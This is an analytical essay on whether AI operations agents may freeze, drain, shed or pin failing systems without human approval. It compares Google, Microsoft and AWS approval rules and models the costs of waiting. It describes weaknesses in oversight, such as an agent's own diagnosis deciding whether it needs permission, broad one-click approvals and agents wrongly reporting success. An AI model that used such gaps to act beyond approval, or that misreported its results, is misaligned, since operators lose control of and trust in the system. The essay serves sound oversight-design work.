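# Letting AI operations agents hold a failing system without approval while humans approve repairs

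## Operations agents, holding moves and repairs

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates incidents in live computer systems and can act on those systems. An incident is an unplanned disruption or degradation of a live service that needs a response, such as a bank's app refusing logins or a shop being unable to take payments. At many large internet companies, site reliability engineers (SREs) respond to incidents. They are software engineers who keep services running and take turns being on call for emergencies. Companies have begun to give agents parts of this work, along with some power to change systems while customers are using them.

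One proposal divides an operations agent's actions by purpose to decide which ones it may take without asking. A holding move aims to stop harm from growing without correcting its cause, while a repair aims to correct the cause. The split policy lets the agent make holding moves without approval and requires a human to approve repairs. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto and Walcer, 2022) compares the two kinds of action to dealing with a leaking roof, where people put a bucket under the drip before they go upstairs to look for the hole. Most householders would want a helper to place the bucket without asking but to check with them before taking tiles off the roof.

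### From alert to repair

An imaginary online shop takes 100 orders a minute. At 14:00 its engineers start releasing a new version of the checkout service. The release reaches another tenth of the machines every five minutes, beginning in the first of three zones, which are groups of data centres in one region that can take over for one another. The new version has a defect that makes every order it handles fail at payment.

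By 14:10 the new version runs on 30% of the machines, and monitoring software pages the on-call engineer. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, in *Incident Management Guide*, advise companies to base such alerts on what users experience, because readings from inside a system are a poor guide to whether users are being harmed. The engineer therefore learns from the alert that checkout is failing, but not why. At Google, a read-only agent called AI Alert provides some of the missing context. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper from May 2026, describe how it intercepts the alert and spends about two minutes gathering recent releases, configuration changes, logs and similar past incidents.

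A second Google agent, AI Operator, then investigates by testing several hypotheses in parallel, and selects an action. After acting, it waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. If it cannot find the cause, or the case is outside its safe limits, it hands its notes to a human. In the shop, such an agent would notice that every failed payment came from a machine with the new version.

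The next step is mitigation, which is reducing the harm to users by whatever means. In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, Kyle Lexmond, a production engineer at Meta, tells newcomers that responders are "not solving the entire problem", only making the customer impact go away. Engineers therefore track time to mitigate, the time from the start of an incident until the harm to users stops, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Google's chapter *Incident Response* puts the steps in the same order: assess the impact, mitigate it, analyse the root cause, and afterwards fix the cause and write up the incident.

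Agents can already help with repairs too. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an agent picks a restart from a closed list of standard mitigations. The engineer approves it, but the restart fails. The agent then notices that no other job in the same cluster is failing, looks through recent changes, and in under two minutes finds a logic error in a configuration update. It writes a correction, which the engineer reviews and submits. This is a demonstration by Google's own staff, so it gives no success rate. It does show the same agent choosing a holding move and writing a repair, so the split policy is more about permission than ability.

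### Four holding moves

A freeze stops releases, configuration changes or other writes. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, an engineer can freeze the shop's release with `kubectl rollout pause deployment/checkout`. According to the command's reference page, *kubectl rollout pause*, the deployment keeps running in its current state, and new updates have no effect until someone resumes it. So the freeze leaves 30% of the shop's machines on the faulty version. Thirty orders a minute keep failing, but that number stops rising.

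Shedding means refusing some traffic or work so that the system can serve the rest. The shop might need to do this if customers kept pressing "pay" and their retries overloaded the payment database. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the command `aws apigatewayv2 update-stage`, with `"ThrottlingRateLimit":2000` in its route settings, caps one route at roughly 2,000 requests a second. Callers above the cap may get the error "429 Too Many Requests". AWS treats the figure as a target that traffic can exceed (*Throttle requests to your HTTP APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*).

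A pin fixes a version, route or setting so that automation cannot change it. On Ubuntu Linux, `apt-mark hold <package>` stops a package from being installed, upgraded or removed automatically, and `apt-mark unhold <package>` cancels the hold. The shop could pin a payment library on the machines that still work, but those machines would then also miss the library's security updates.

Draining a machine, cluster or site means moving traffic away from it so that it serves no users. In AWS, the command `aws arc-zonal-shift start-zonal-shift`, with options such as `--away-from use1-az1 --expires-in 10m`, takes one zone out of service for ten minutes. This is the shop's strongest move at 14:10 because the faulty version is still only in the first zone. Draining that zone sends every order to machines running the old version. But the other two zones must then carry the whole load, and according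 to AWS's console instructions, *Starting, updating, or canceling a zonal shift*, the engineer must tick a box acknowledging the loss of capacity before the shift begins.

Of these four commands, only the zonal shift requires an end time, which can initially be set no more than three days ahead. The other three last until someone reverses them, so each can become an open hold, a holding move that is still in force because nobody has repaired the fault or lifted the hold.

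### Where the intuition comes from

The split policy builds on an older idea, the generic mitigation. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, defines it as an action that is useful against a wide variety of outages. Its most important property is that responders can use it before they fully understand what has gone wrong. Mace compares two timelines for the same outage. In the first, users suffer until the engineer has investigated the problem, found the perfect fix and applied it. In the second, the engineer stops the harm by applying a generic mitigation right after the page, then investigates without that pressure. Mace argues that diagnosis is hard to speed up, so teams gain more by building tools that do not depend on it.

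Google's incident chapter describes an outage in which customers in Europe could not create new clusters on Google's hosted Kubernetes service for 6 hours and 40 minutes. Responders had traced the problem to a corrupt software image by 9:56 a.m., but errors did not reach zero until 12:11 p.m. In hindsight, Google judged that rolling all images back to a known good state would have ended the harm by 10:00, which is plausible.

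It only partly supports the split policy, though. The responders lacked a quick rollback tool, and nobody was withholding permission. Mace's timelines likewise compare acting early with acting late, and a human engineer takes the action in both. This supports holding a system before diagnosing the fault, but not yet letting an agent do so without a human.

Mace also warns that any mitigation can fail. An engineer who drains one site after a bad release may see the same errors 30 minutes later, when the next site receives the release. Responders must at least know what kind of failure they face, and sometimes they can't tell for hours. Lexmond recounts an eight-hour overload in which machines crashed under load, recovered and crashed again. The team dropped client requests, which didn't help. It also cut off all traffic to two regions, but both failed again when it brought them back. The mitigation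 that worked took someone with deep knowledge of the system to think of. One of the system's original engineers made every machine report itself healthy, which spread the traffic evenly, and recovery began.

### The policy and the case for it

Under the split policy, the agent may freeze, shed, pin or drain without approval during an incident. It may also diagnose the fault and prepare a repair, but before applying the repair it must stop at an approval gate, where it waits for a named human to accept or refuse the proposed action. Whether an action needs approval depends on its purpose, whereas Google's autonomy levels depend on how much of the work an agent has earned the right to do alone.

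The first argument for the policy is that approval takes time. According to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, Google's SREs typically have a target of five minutes just to acknowledge a page. They then need more time to read the evidence and decide. Even people already at their keyboards can be slow to reach. In another incident, Lexmond suspected a particular change early but could not reverse it with unfamiliar tools. Lexmond asked for help in a chat, where the request got lost among many other messages.

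The harm grows while an agent waits for approval. Suppose the shop's agent is ready to freeze the release at 14:12, and the engineers will have a repair in place at 15:00. If the agent freezes at once, 30 orders a minute fail for 48 minutes, 1,440 in all. If it waits ten minutes for approval, the release reaches 40% of the machines at 14:15 and 50% at 14:20, and 2,290 orders fail over the same period. The wait causes 850 more failed orders, most of them after the approval arrives, because the freeze then holds the release at 50% of the machines. By 14:22 the faulty version has also spread into the second zone, so draining the first no longer clears the errors.

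The last and weakest of the three points in the case is that a hold seems easy to undo. If the agent has misread the situation, somebody can resume the release or cancel the zonal shift, and the shop has lost a few minutes of progress. But reversibility, meaning how likely it is that people can undo an action and how quickly, has to include side effects. A customer whom the shop turned away at 14:15 may have bought elsewhere by 14:20.

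So in the shop, the agent could pause the release, drain the first zone, cap retries and pin the payment library without approval. It would need a human to approve a corrected version of the checkout code, or a change to the records of customers who paid without receiving an order. The rule alone doesn't settle who may lift a hold, which matters because lifting one can cause damage. In 2017 a Google developer contained a fault in a software release for the Google Home speaker by stopping the release at 25% of users. The team then blamed the wrong bug, raised a traffic limit and resumed the release. According to Google, this caused users to lose up to half of their requests over a weekend.

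### Commands that hold in one incident and repair in another

Several of the most useful emergency actions are hard to classify by purpose. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is the most common generic mitigation according to Mace, and it is also the hardest to classify. On Cloud Run, Google Cloud's service for running web applications, an engineer can send all traffic to a named version with a command like `gcloud run services update-traffic checkout --to-revisions checkout-0041=100`. If version 41 already serves everyone, the command is a pin, since it replaces the `--to-latest` setting described in Google Cloud's *update traffic*, which sends traffic to each new version as it appears. If version 42 is live and broken, the same command is a rollback and removes the defect from the running system.

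The checkout service can supply both readings for each of the borderline actions.

| Action | Holds when | Repairs when |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The payment provider changed its message format, and the old version happens to tolerate the change | The new version introduced the defect |
| Restart | A memory leak will fill the machines again within hours | A rare deadlock has stopped the process, and a fresh start clears it |
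| Failover (switching to a standby system) | The main database has a fault that someone must still fix before switching back | The main database is beyond saving, and the standby replaces it for good |
| Adding capacity | The new version wastes processor time, and extra machines cover the waste | Demand has outgrown the number of machines |
| Switching off a feature | The discount-code feature crashes checkout, and its code still needs correcting | Someone switched the feature on by mistake |

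These actions can also do harm, depending on facts that the command does not contain. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas note that a rollback is generally safe except while the service is receiving a configuration update. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that when AI tools help engineers ship dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back may remove security patches released in between. Adding machines may not rescue a service that has already entered what Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* calls a death spiral. The chapter also tells engineers to identify the source of the failure before restarting servers, because restarting servers whose caches are empty can amplify the collapse. That advice is hard to reconcile with acting before diagnosis.

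The four core moves also carry risk. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say a drain may be low-risk in normal conditions but high-risk when a region is at its peak. Google describes shedding as "a big hammer" in its chapter on cascading failures. A service that keeps crashing may have to refuse 99% of its traffic to recover, and it may collapse again when the traffic returns if nobody has dealt with the trigger.

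A company could require approval for every borderline action. That would keep the rule clear, but the agent could no longer use the engineers' most common remedy without approval. If the company instead lets the agent classify each case, the agent in effect decides whether it needs permission, because the classification depends on the cause of the fault and the agent diagnoses that cause. An agent that wrongly blames the payment provider, for example, would treat a rollback as a hold and proceed without asking.

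Whether the split policy is a good one depends on three questions. The first is whether holding moves have a small blast radius in practice and whether people can undo them. Blast radius means how much of the system, or how many users, an action can affect if it goes wrong. The second question is how often the agent makes false holds, meaning holds made when there was no fault or when holding could not reduce the harm. Mace wanted emergency buttons that any engineer would press "at the slightest suspicion they might help". That is sensible advice for a tired engineer, but it is a doubtful standard for software that handles every alert a company receives. The third question is whether people who approve only the repairs still control the response, when the agent has already chosen what to stop, whom to turn away and how long the hold lasts while it waits for an answer.

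## Policy documents: what Google, Microsoft and Amazon let their agents do without approval

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run the three largest cloud platforms, have all published rules for when their operations agents must wait for human approval. Google uses its agent on its own services. Microsoft and Amazon sell theirs, so some of their rules are settings that customers can change. The rules are recent and still changing. For example, Amazon's agent could not change a customer's systems at all until August 2026.

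Google decides whether an agent needs approval mainly by how risky the action is at that moment, Microsoft by what triggered the agent, and Amazon by whether the action changes anything. None of the three bases the decision on whether the action holds a failing system or repairs it.

### Google: risk and track record

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy. At L0 people do everything. At L1 software monitors the service and investigates alerts, while people choose the response and carry it out. An L2 agent can also carry out a change once a human has approved the plan. An L3 agent approves its own plans, but only for specific, well-defined scenarios, and people often get a notification. At L4 the agent handles the whole incident. If its first mitigation doesn't work, it tries another, and if an action makes things worse, it can roll that action back.

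One agent can have different levels for different work. Google's AI Operator is at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. The white paper doesn't define "minor", but it describes routine, predictable incidents that Google ultimately wants agents to handle alone, such as a local capacity shortage or a familiar task failure that soon passes.

To move from L2 to L3, an agent must keep scoring well against what Google calls golden data, which are past incidents with mitigations verified by human experts. An answer of "rollback" earns nothing unless it names the exact program and version. Much of the data comes from on-call engineers. When one of them declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which actions mitigated it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This is a sensible way to collect data without overburdening engineers, but it starts from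 incidents that somebody mitigated. The data therefore probably includes few alerts for which the right response was to do nothing, so an agent could score well and still make false holds.

A good score doesn't give AI Operator direct access to the infrastructure either. Every action goes through a gateway called Actus. Suppose the agent wants to drain a cell, a group of machines that receives a share of a service's traffic. The request goes roughly as follows:

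1. AI Operator picks the drain from a list of available tools and asks Actus to evaluate it. The agent cannot run the drain script itself.
2. Actus fills in the details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. It performs a dry run, which predicts the effect of the drain without changing anything.
4. It checks that the drain targets an open incident, and looks for other actions already under way.
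5. It verifies that enough capacity is available, and applies a global rate limit. These two checks are the same for an agent and a human.
6. It weighs the risk under current conditions. Google's list of conditions includes releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and how much of the service's allowance for failures is left. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.
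7. After the drain, it polls the infrastructure to see whether the action succeeded.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions across the whole company. A companion post by Stevan Malesevic and Christopher Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, adds that every agent needs an automated or manual backup. A manual backup depends on engineers who can still do the work by hand, but the white paper calls it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially.

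These checks limit blast radius better than the split policy does. Under the split policy, a drain is a holding move at any hour, so the agent may always make it. Actus would stop the same drain if the remaining cells lacked capacity, and during a regional peak it would probably refer the drain to an engineer. The checks do less to prevent false holds. Requiring an open incident prevents an agent from draining cells when nothing is wrong, but during an incident, a drain that cannot help can pass as easily as a useful one.

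The downgrade from L3 to L2 means the agent is most likely to lose its autonomy during a severe outage, when production looks most abnormal and waiting does the most harm. In the online shop from the earlier example, 30% of orders were failing when the agent was ready to freeze the release. That is not a minor incident, so under Google's rules the agent would presumably have had to ask for approval. Google appears to accept the delay because a wrong action in a system that is already failing can do a lot of damage. The split policy instead lets the agent hold the system without asking, however severe the outage.

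Google's published rules cover the start of a hold much more thoroughly than the end. AI Operator's loop ends once the alert clears, but draining a cell can clear the alert without fixing the cell's machines. As described, the loop has no later step for restoring traffic or finding someone to repair the cell. Only the definition of L4 requires the agent to stay with an incident until the system is back in the desired state, and AI Operator is not at L4.

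### Microsoft: the kind of incident

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the company's Azure SRE Agent investigates in Review mode, then proposes an action with Approve and Deny buttons. Only people with the product's administrator role can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts at once and reports what it did. Customers choose the mode separately for each scheduled task and each incident response plan (the instructions for one kind of incident), so the same restart may need approval after one alert but not after another.

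Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. A new agent starts in Review, but that agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. The version of these instructions on Microsoft's main documentation site also contradicts itself. It says that customers don't set run modes at the agent level, then a few lines later says to set a global mode when creating the agent. A team could easily read that Review is the default, write a plan for production incidents without changing the autonomy setting, and end up with an agent that acts without approval.

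That mistake is less likely to do harm because, according to Microsoft, new agents can only read until the customer grants write permission. The agent can then run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, including ones that resize machines and ones that grant access rights to other accounts. In every mode, the product blocks deletions and all commands for Key Vault, where customers store passwords and encryption keys. It also does not change any resource that the customer has locked as read-only. Blocking deletions removes the most obvious irreversible actions, but an update that overwrites a working configuration can also be hard to undo.

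Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds further rules, an agent in Review mode can send emails and post messages without approval. A sent email can't be recalled, even if it wrongly tells customers that their payments are safe.

Microsoft advises new customers to start in Review, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous for "patterns you're always approving". Like Google, Microsoft wants the agent to earn autonomy, but its evidence is much weaker. Google compares the agent's answer with one that an expert has verified. An approval record shows only that someone clicked Approve, and an engineer who has stopped reading the proposals will still approve all of them. There may also be very few incidents of any one kind in a month.

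An example from Microsoft shows that the product only loosely separates holding a failing system from repairing it. At 3:47 a.m. an alert fires because a web application is using 94% of its memory. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30, that there were no recent releases, and that a restart resolved a similar incident in January. It proposes another restart. A human approves the restart, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

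Microsoft calls this restart a fix, but memory that climbs steadily without a recent release suggests a leak. If January's restart didn't cure it, this one won't either, which would make it a holding move. Under the split policy, the agent could have restarted the system without waking anyone, which seems right for perhaps a minute of downtime. Closing the incident afterwards is the bigger problem, because nobody then looks for the leak.

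Customers could use Azure's permissions to build something close to the split policy. Microsoft's agent asks a user for temporary access when it lacks permission for a change, even in Autonomous mode. So a customer could run the agent in that mode and give its account permission only for chosen holding commands, such as restarting an application or shifting traffic. The agent would run those commands without approval and would have to ask for access to do anything else.

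Customers could also use Microsoft's Tool Access Policies, which set individual tools to allow, ask or deny and override the run mode. These look less suitable because the agent changes Azure through one general command-line tool, so a single rule would treat a restart and a configuration change alike. With either method, the customer must sort commands into holds and repairs in advance, and restarts and rollbacks can be both.

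### Amazon: any change at all

The agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS) began as an investigation tool, and in late 2025 AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. On 25 August 2026 AWS added "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. According to the company's *What's new*, actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and AWS's audit log records which operator gave each approval.

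Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the feature three days later and quoted AWS's guide to directed actions at length. The customer first creates a role that sets the maximum permissions the agent can have. AWS's ready-made policy for this role permits almost everything outside identity and credential services. But the agent never works with all of those permissions, because when an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources it affects. The agent also cannot get credentials for any operation that isn't on AWS's list of supported operations.

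Takayama tried two faults from a demonstration kit. In the first, the network rule that lets an application reach its database was missing. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, the application had lost a network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered after the agent added the route. Both plans were repairs, since each would restore what was missing. The test confirms that the approval gate works as AWS describes, but two staged faults can't show how good the agent's plans usually are.

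Some actions remain off limits even after a human approves them. The agent refuses to delete resources, because AWS wants operators to do that with their own credentials. It won't change permissions boundaries, which limit what an account may do, because they also limit the agent. It won't start a server or program that carries its own access role, because the agent could then do indirectly what it may not do itself. The split policy has no such category, so an agent following it may take any action that a human has approved.

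AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a reference page for programmers, describes how the agent pauses, sends a request with an identifier, and resumes when an answer of APPROVED or REJECTED comes back. The page gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples of the buttons an operator might see. It doesn't define "Approve Broader", but the label suggests that one click can approve more than the operation on the screen. If so, a tired operator in the middle of an incident could let the agent do much more without further approval.

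AWS has since expanded what the agent can do but still requires approval. AWS's *Document history* records that on 20 November 2026 it expanded directed actions on outside services such as GitHub and PagerDuty. On 2 December it added instructions for running a mitigation plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes. The agent, by then renamed AWS Ops Agent, proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve".

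The advantage of this rule over the split policy is that software can tell from a command whether it changes anything, without knowing the cause of the fault, so the agent's diagnosis doesn't affect whether it needs permission. The disadvantage is that a freeze has to wait for approval as long as a repair does. AWS also doesn't distinguish between the two. Its examples of "immediate mitigation" include raising a capacity limit, which may only delay the failure, and adding a missing check to the code that publishes messages, which corrects the cause.

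AWS also sees waiting for approval as a problem. On 1 December 2026 it previewed Greenlight, a service that turns a customer's rules for its agents into mathematical logic and proves that the agents will stay within them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company is aiming the service at businesses whose agents constantly wait for people. Such a proof could guarantee that an agent never drains more than one zone at a time. Proving that an agent only makes holding moves would be much harder, because a command like a rollback can be either a hold or a repair.

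### Where the split policy would differ

In the shop example, the agent tries to freeze the release at 14:12 and later tries to change a faulty setting in the live system. The three sets of rules would apply to these actions as follows.

| Agent | Freezing the release | Correcting the setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI Operator (Google) | Asks, because the incident is not minor | Asks, for the same reason |
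| Azure SRE Agent, default for response plans | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Azure SRE Agent, recommended for production | Asks | Asks |
| AWS Ops Agent | Asks | Asks |
| An agent under the split policy | Acts alone | Asks |

In practice, Google comes closest to letting agents hold a failing system while humans approve repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues name traffic drains and capacity increases as tools for Actus, so an agent that acts alone on a minor incident will often be holding the system rather than repairing it. But the golden data also include rollbacks, and none of Google's rules depends on whether an action corrects the cause.

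For repairs that involve new code, companies already do most of what the split policy requires. In the Google demonstration with a faulty configuration update, an engineer reviewed the agent's correction before submitting it. AWS describes a pipeline in which its operations agent passes a diagnosis to a coding agent, which writes the correction and opens a request for review. A human then approves the request, which is the only manual step before the new code goes live. The split policy is unusual in letting agents hold a failing system without approval during a serious incident. Google's agent loses that freedom as the risk rises, Amazon's never has it, and Microsoft advises its customers against granting it.

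The three companies' caution is weak evidence against letting agents hold a failing system without approval. It is still some evidence, because they know their own systems well and two of them have a commercial interest in selling agents that do more. But a cloud provider gets the blame if its agent breaks a customer's service, while the customer suffers most of the harm from a slow approval. A company running its own systems might reasonably choose differently.

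### The published results

The companies also publish figures for how much their agents help. Google's best figure comes from a randomised comparison, in which on-call engineers who received an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident had a mean time to mitigate 10% lower than engineers who didn't. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also report a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that gather the evidence for a particular incident, though only for incidents the dashboards support. Both are L1 tools, so people chose the mitigation and carried it out. The figures show that faster diagnosis helps engineers, but they don't measure what happens when an agent acts alone.

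Amazon's figures have the same limit. AWS reports that customers who tried its agent in preview cut their time to resolve incidents by up to 75%. The agent couldn't change anything at that stage, so the saving came from faster investigation. The 75% is also a best case. In an example from AWS, Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes, compared with an estimated two hours without the agent.

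Policy documents are good evidence of what a company intends its agent to do and which risks worried the people who wrote the rules, but not of whether the rules work. Google says that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents and that it stores a full record of every run. Those records could show how often the agent acted alone, how many of its drains helped, and how long the cells stayed empty afterwards, but the white paper gives none of those numbers.

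## Decision analysis: when holding before asking costs less than waiting

Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish rules for when an agent must ask for approval, but no calculation of the harm from waiting for it. A rough calculation needs only arithmetic. An agent can drain a cell at once and tell the engineer afterwards, or it can ask first and wait. While the agent waits, the fault continues to harm users. But draining the cell immediately may slow the service unnecessarily, and may occasionally cause a larger failure than the original fault.

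Seven quantities determine which choice is cheaper:

- p, the chance that the fault is real and that this hold addresses it
- h, the harm that the fault does per minute
- e, the share of that harm that the hold stops
- c, the hold's own cost per minute
- q, the chance that the hold sets off a larger failure
- L, the cost of that larger failure
- T, the minutes until a human decides

Over T minutes, a hold that works saves e·h·T, so the expected saving is p·e·h·T. The hold costs c·T whether or not it works, and the risk of a larger failure adds q·L on average. Holding first is therefore cheaper when

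p·e·h·T > c·T + q·L

or, after dividing both sides by e·h·T, when

p > (c + qL/T) / (e·h)

### Worked figures

Suppose a fault costs the online shop $2,000 a minute, or about 30 failed orders at $67 each (all figures here are invented). A drain would prevent 80% of that loss but cost $200 a minute, because pages would load more slowly from distant machines and some customers would leave. If the drain set off a cascading failure, the shop would lose $500,000.

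| Chance of a larger failure (q) | Minutes until a human decides (T) | Hold first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 15 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 15 | 1.17, so never |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.17, so never |

If the wait for the engineer is 15 minutes and draining the cell carries a 0.1% risk, the agent should drain it even if the odds are five to one against the drain helping. If the same command carries a 5% risk, the agent should wait for the engineer even when it is certain of its diagnosis.

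q is also the hardest of the seven numbers to estimate. A company that has drained cells 300 times without a disaster can be 95% confident only that q is below about 1%. q also varies with the target. In records from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, restarting a single service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177 (Bindschaedler, 2026, *Rebooting Microreboot*).

Published research doesn't fill the gap. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analyses more than 100 major failures in Google's network, but it can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the operations that went well. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on operations agents and finds fairly strong evidence about diagnosis but much less about agents that change systems.

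Faster approval strengthens the case for asking first. With q at 1%, the agent should often drain at once if approval takes fifteen minutes, but should always wait if it takes three. A team with engineers at their desks around the clock therefore has less reason to let its agent hold a system without approval than a small company whose only engineer is asleep.

The derivation applies to repairs as well as holds. Suppose a repair, such as correcting one setting, would stop all the harm, has no running cost, and has a 1% chance of causing the $500,000 failure. With a 15-minute wait, the agent should make this repair without asking if p exceeds 0.17, which is half the threshold for the equally risky drain. The split policy would let the agent start the drain without approval but make it wait for approval to correct the setting.

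A defender of the policy could reply that p is usually lower for repairs, because a repair has to match the cause of the fault, while a drain can work when the agent knows only where the fault is. A bad change to customer records can also do permanent damage. Both points seem right on average, but they treat an action's purpose as a stand-in for p, q and L. A company that can estimate those directly would do better to use them.

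### Drains that are safe only one at a time

An agent can correctly estimate the risk of its own drain and still help cause an outage. If ten equal cells share the shop's traffic and an agent drains one, the other nine take over its load.

| Cells drained | Load on each remaining cell, normal hours | Load on each remaining cell, regional peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85% |
| One | 78% | 94% |
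| Two | 88% | 106% |
| Three | 100% | 121% |

Suppose three agents each find a fault in a different cell during normal hours. Each calculates that draining its cell would leave the others at a comfortable 78% of capacity. If all three drain their cells, the remaining cells run at 100% and have no room for a broken machine or a small rise in traffic. At the peak, even two drains are too many. The table illustrates why Papapanagiotou and colleagues treat a drain as low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk at a regional peak.

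When load slightly exceeds capacity, far more requests can fail than the excess. In an example from Google's chapter on cascading failures, a cluster handling 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after its neighbour fails. Its servers run short of resources and some crash, so it completes well under 1,000. Such an overload can spread through a whole service in a couple of minutes, before most engineers could read an approval request. The chapter lists drains among the possible triggers. In the shop, q might be 0.1% for the first drain and 5% for the third, so the third would never be worth making without asking.

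Agents working on the same system can also undermine each other without any overload. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster. One had to find every service running a faulty version and restore the good version. The other was preparing a trial release of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the trial release existed, and the second copied the faulty version into the trial release before the first corrected it. Neither agent had reasoned badly and both reported success, but the faulty trial release was still there, ready to receive customers' traffic.

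Across ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Agents should do much better in ordinary incidents, since most don't involve such direct competition. Lyu and colleagues' system, which notified each agent of conflicting changes and let it correct its own work, came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after another and finished 1.4 times as fast.

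A hold can also interact badly with older automation. Google's *Managing Load* describes a fictional dress shop that serves customers from three regions. One region gets busy first and starts shedding requests. The errors it returns take little processor time, so the load balancer, which spreads traffic according to processor use, treats that region as efficient and sends it more. The region ends up with 400 requests a second and refuses most of them, while the other two get about 40 each. An operations agent that sheds traffic in one region could cause the same problem.

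Shared checks can prevent much of this. *A Network-State Management Service*, by Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, describes a system that merges changes proposed by independent network programs while enforcing safety limits for the whole network. Three capacity checks in the same second could all predict 78%, so Bindschaedler's system handles actions on the same service one at a time and rejects a plan if its assumptions no longer hold when its turn comes.

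The split policy grants permission one action at a time, so it has no such limit. A company could add one, for example by letting agents keep one cell out of service without approval but requiring human approval for a second.

### Reversible but not harmless

Bindschaedler labels recovery actions by how software can undo them, but warns that "a reversible action can still cause harm before reversal". A rate limit counts as reversible because software can remove it, even though removing it doesn't bring back lost customers.

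*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure based on how easily a system can undo an action without leftover side effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, it assigns 0.90 to a configuration rollback, 0.45 to rate limiting, 0.30 to shifting traffic, 0.20 to a drain and 0.10 to a restart. The paper's software combines this score with the action's estimated blast radius to decide whether the agent must ask. At the default setting, the agent may always roll back a configuration without asking. It must ask before a drain if the drain's estimated blast radius is more than half that of the widest-reaching action it is considering.

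The scores rank a drain far below a rollback, which is nearly the opposite of the split policy when the rollback removes the fault. The size of that gap seems odd, and the scores come from only 30 hand-labelled recovery records. But they show how much the case for holding first depends on whether "reversible" includes side effects.

Some holds destroy information that engineers need for the repair. A restart clears the memory that might have shown what went wrong. It can also corrupt work in progress, according to *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scores blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty separately. After a drain, the faulty machines no longer receive the requests that triggered the fault, so the symptoms may disappear. If other software then deletes the idle machines to save money, their logs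 may be lost too.

Other costs grow with time. A pin on the payment library costs almost nothing on the first afternoon, but it could cost a great deal once somebody publishes a security flaw in the pinned version, because the pin blocks the patch. As an invented example, suppose a hold's cost starts at $200 a minute and rises by $10 every minute. With p at 0.5, the hold saves an average of $800 a minute, so after an hour each further minute costs more than it saves. If the hold had an end time, somebody would at least have to decide whether to renew it.

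Undoing a hold may not end a failure that the hold set off, either. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastable failures, in which a temporary problem has effects that outlast it. In a retry storm, for example, customers' software repeats requests that got no answer, and the repeats keep the servers too busy to answer. In Google's example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, traffic must fall to about 1,000.

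So in the shop, cancelling the third drain might not rescue the other cells, and shedding a little traffic might turn customers away without stopping any of the harm. The value of e also depends on which hold the agent chooses. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports that on servers running AI models, suspending work already under way ended a persistent slowdown far more reliably than shedding new work. If e falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the lowest threshold in the table of worked figures rises from 0.15 to 0.58.

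### When the old version is no longer safe

The risk that a rollback will remove later security patches grows as engineers release more changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the term for a proposed change to a program's code. Suppose version 42 of the shop's checkout introduced a slow memory leak, and engineers released eighteen more versions before anyone noticed. Going back to version 41 removes the leak, but it also removes the changes made in those eighteen versions, one of which may have stopped the shop from charging some customers twice.

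Suppose one change in a hundred is something the shop can't safely lose (again an invented figure). A rollback past ten changes then has about a 10% chance of removing at least one of those. Many companies hope AI coding tools will quadruple the number of changes their engineers make. The same rollback would then go past forty changes, and the chance would be 33%. A long freeze can lead to the same problem, because engineers keep finishing changes during it. If they release all of those changes together afterwards and one is faulty, a rollback removes them all.

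Google proposes two remedies. Feature flags let engineers switch off one piece of code and leave the rest running, and AI could write patches quickly enough to make a rollback unnecessary. A patch that corrects the fault is a repair, so it would need approval under the split policy. If rollbacks become too risky, more incidents will depend on a human approving a patch.

### Chow's rule for declining to decide

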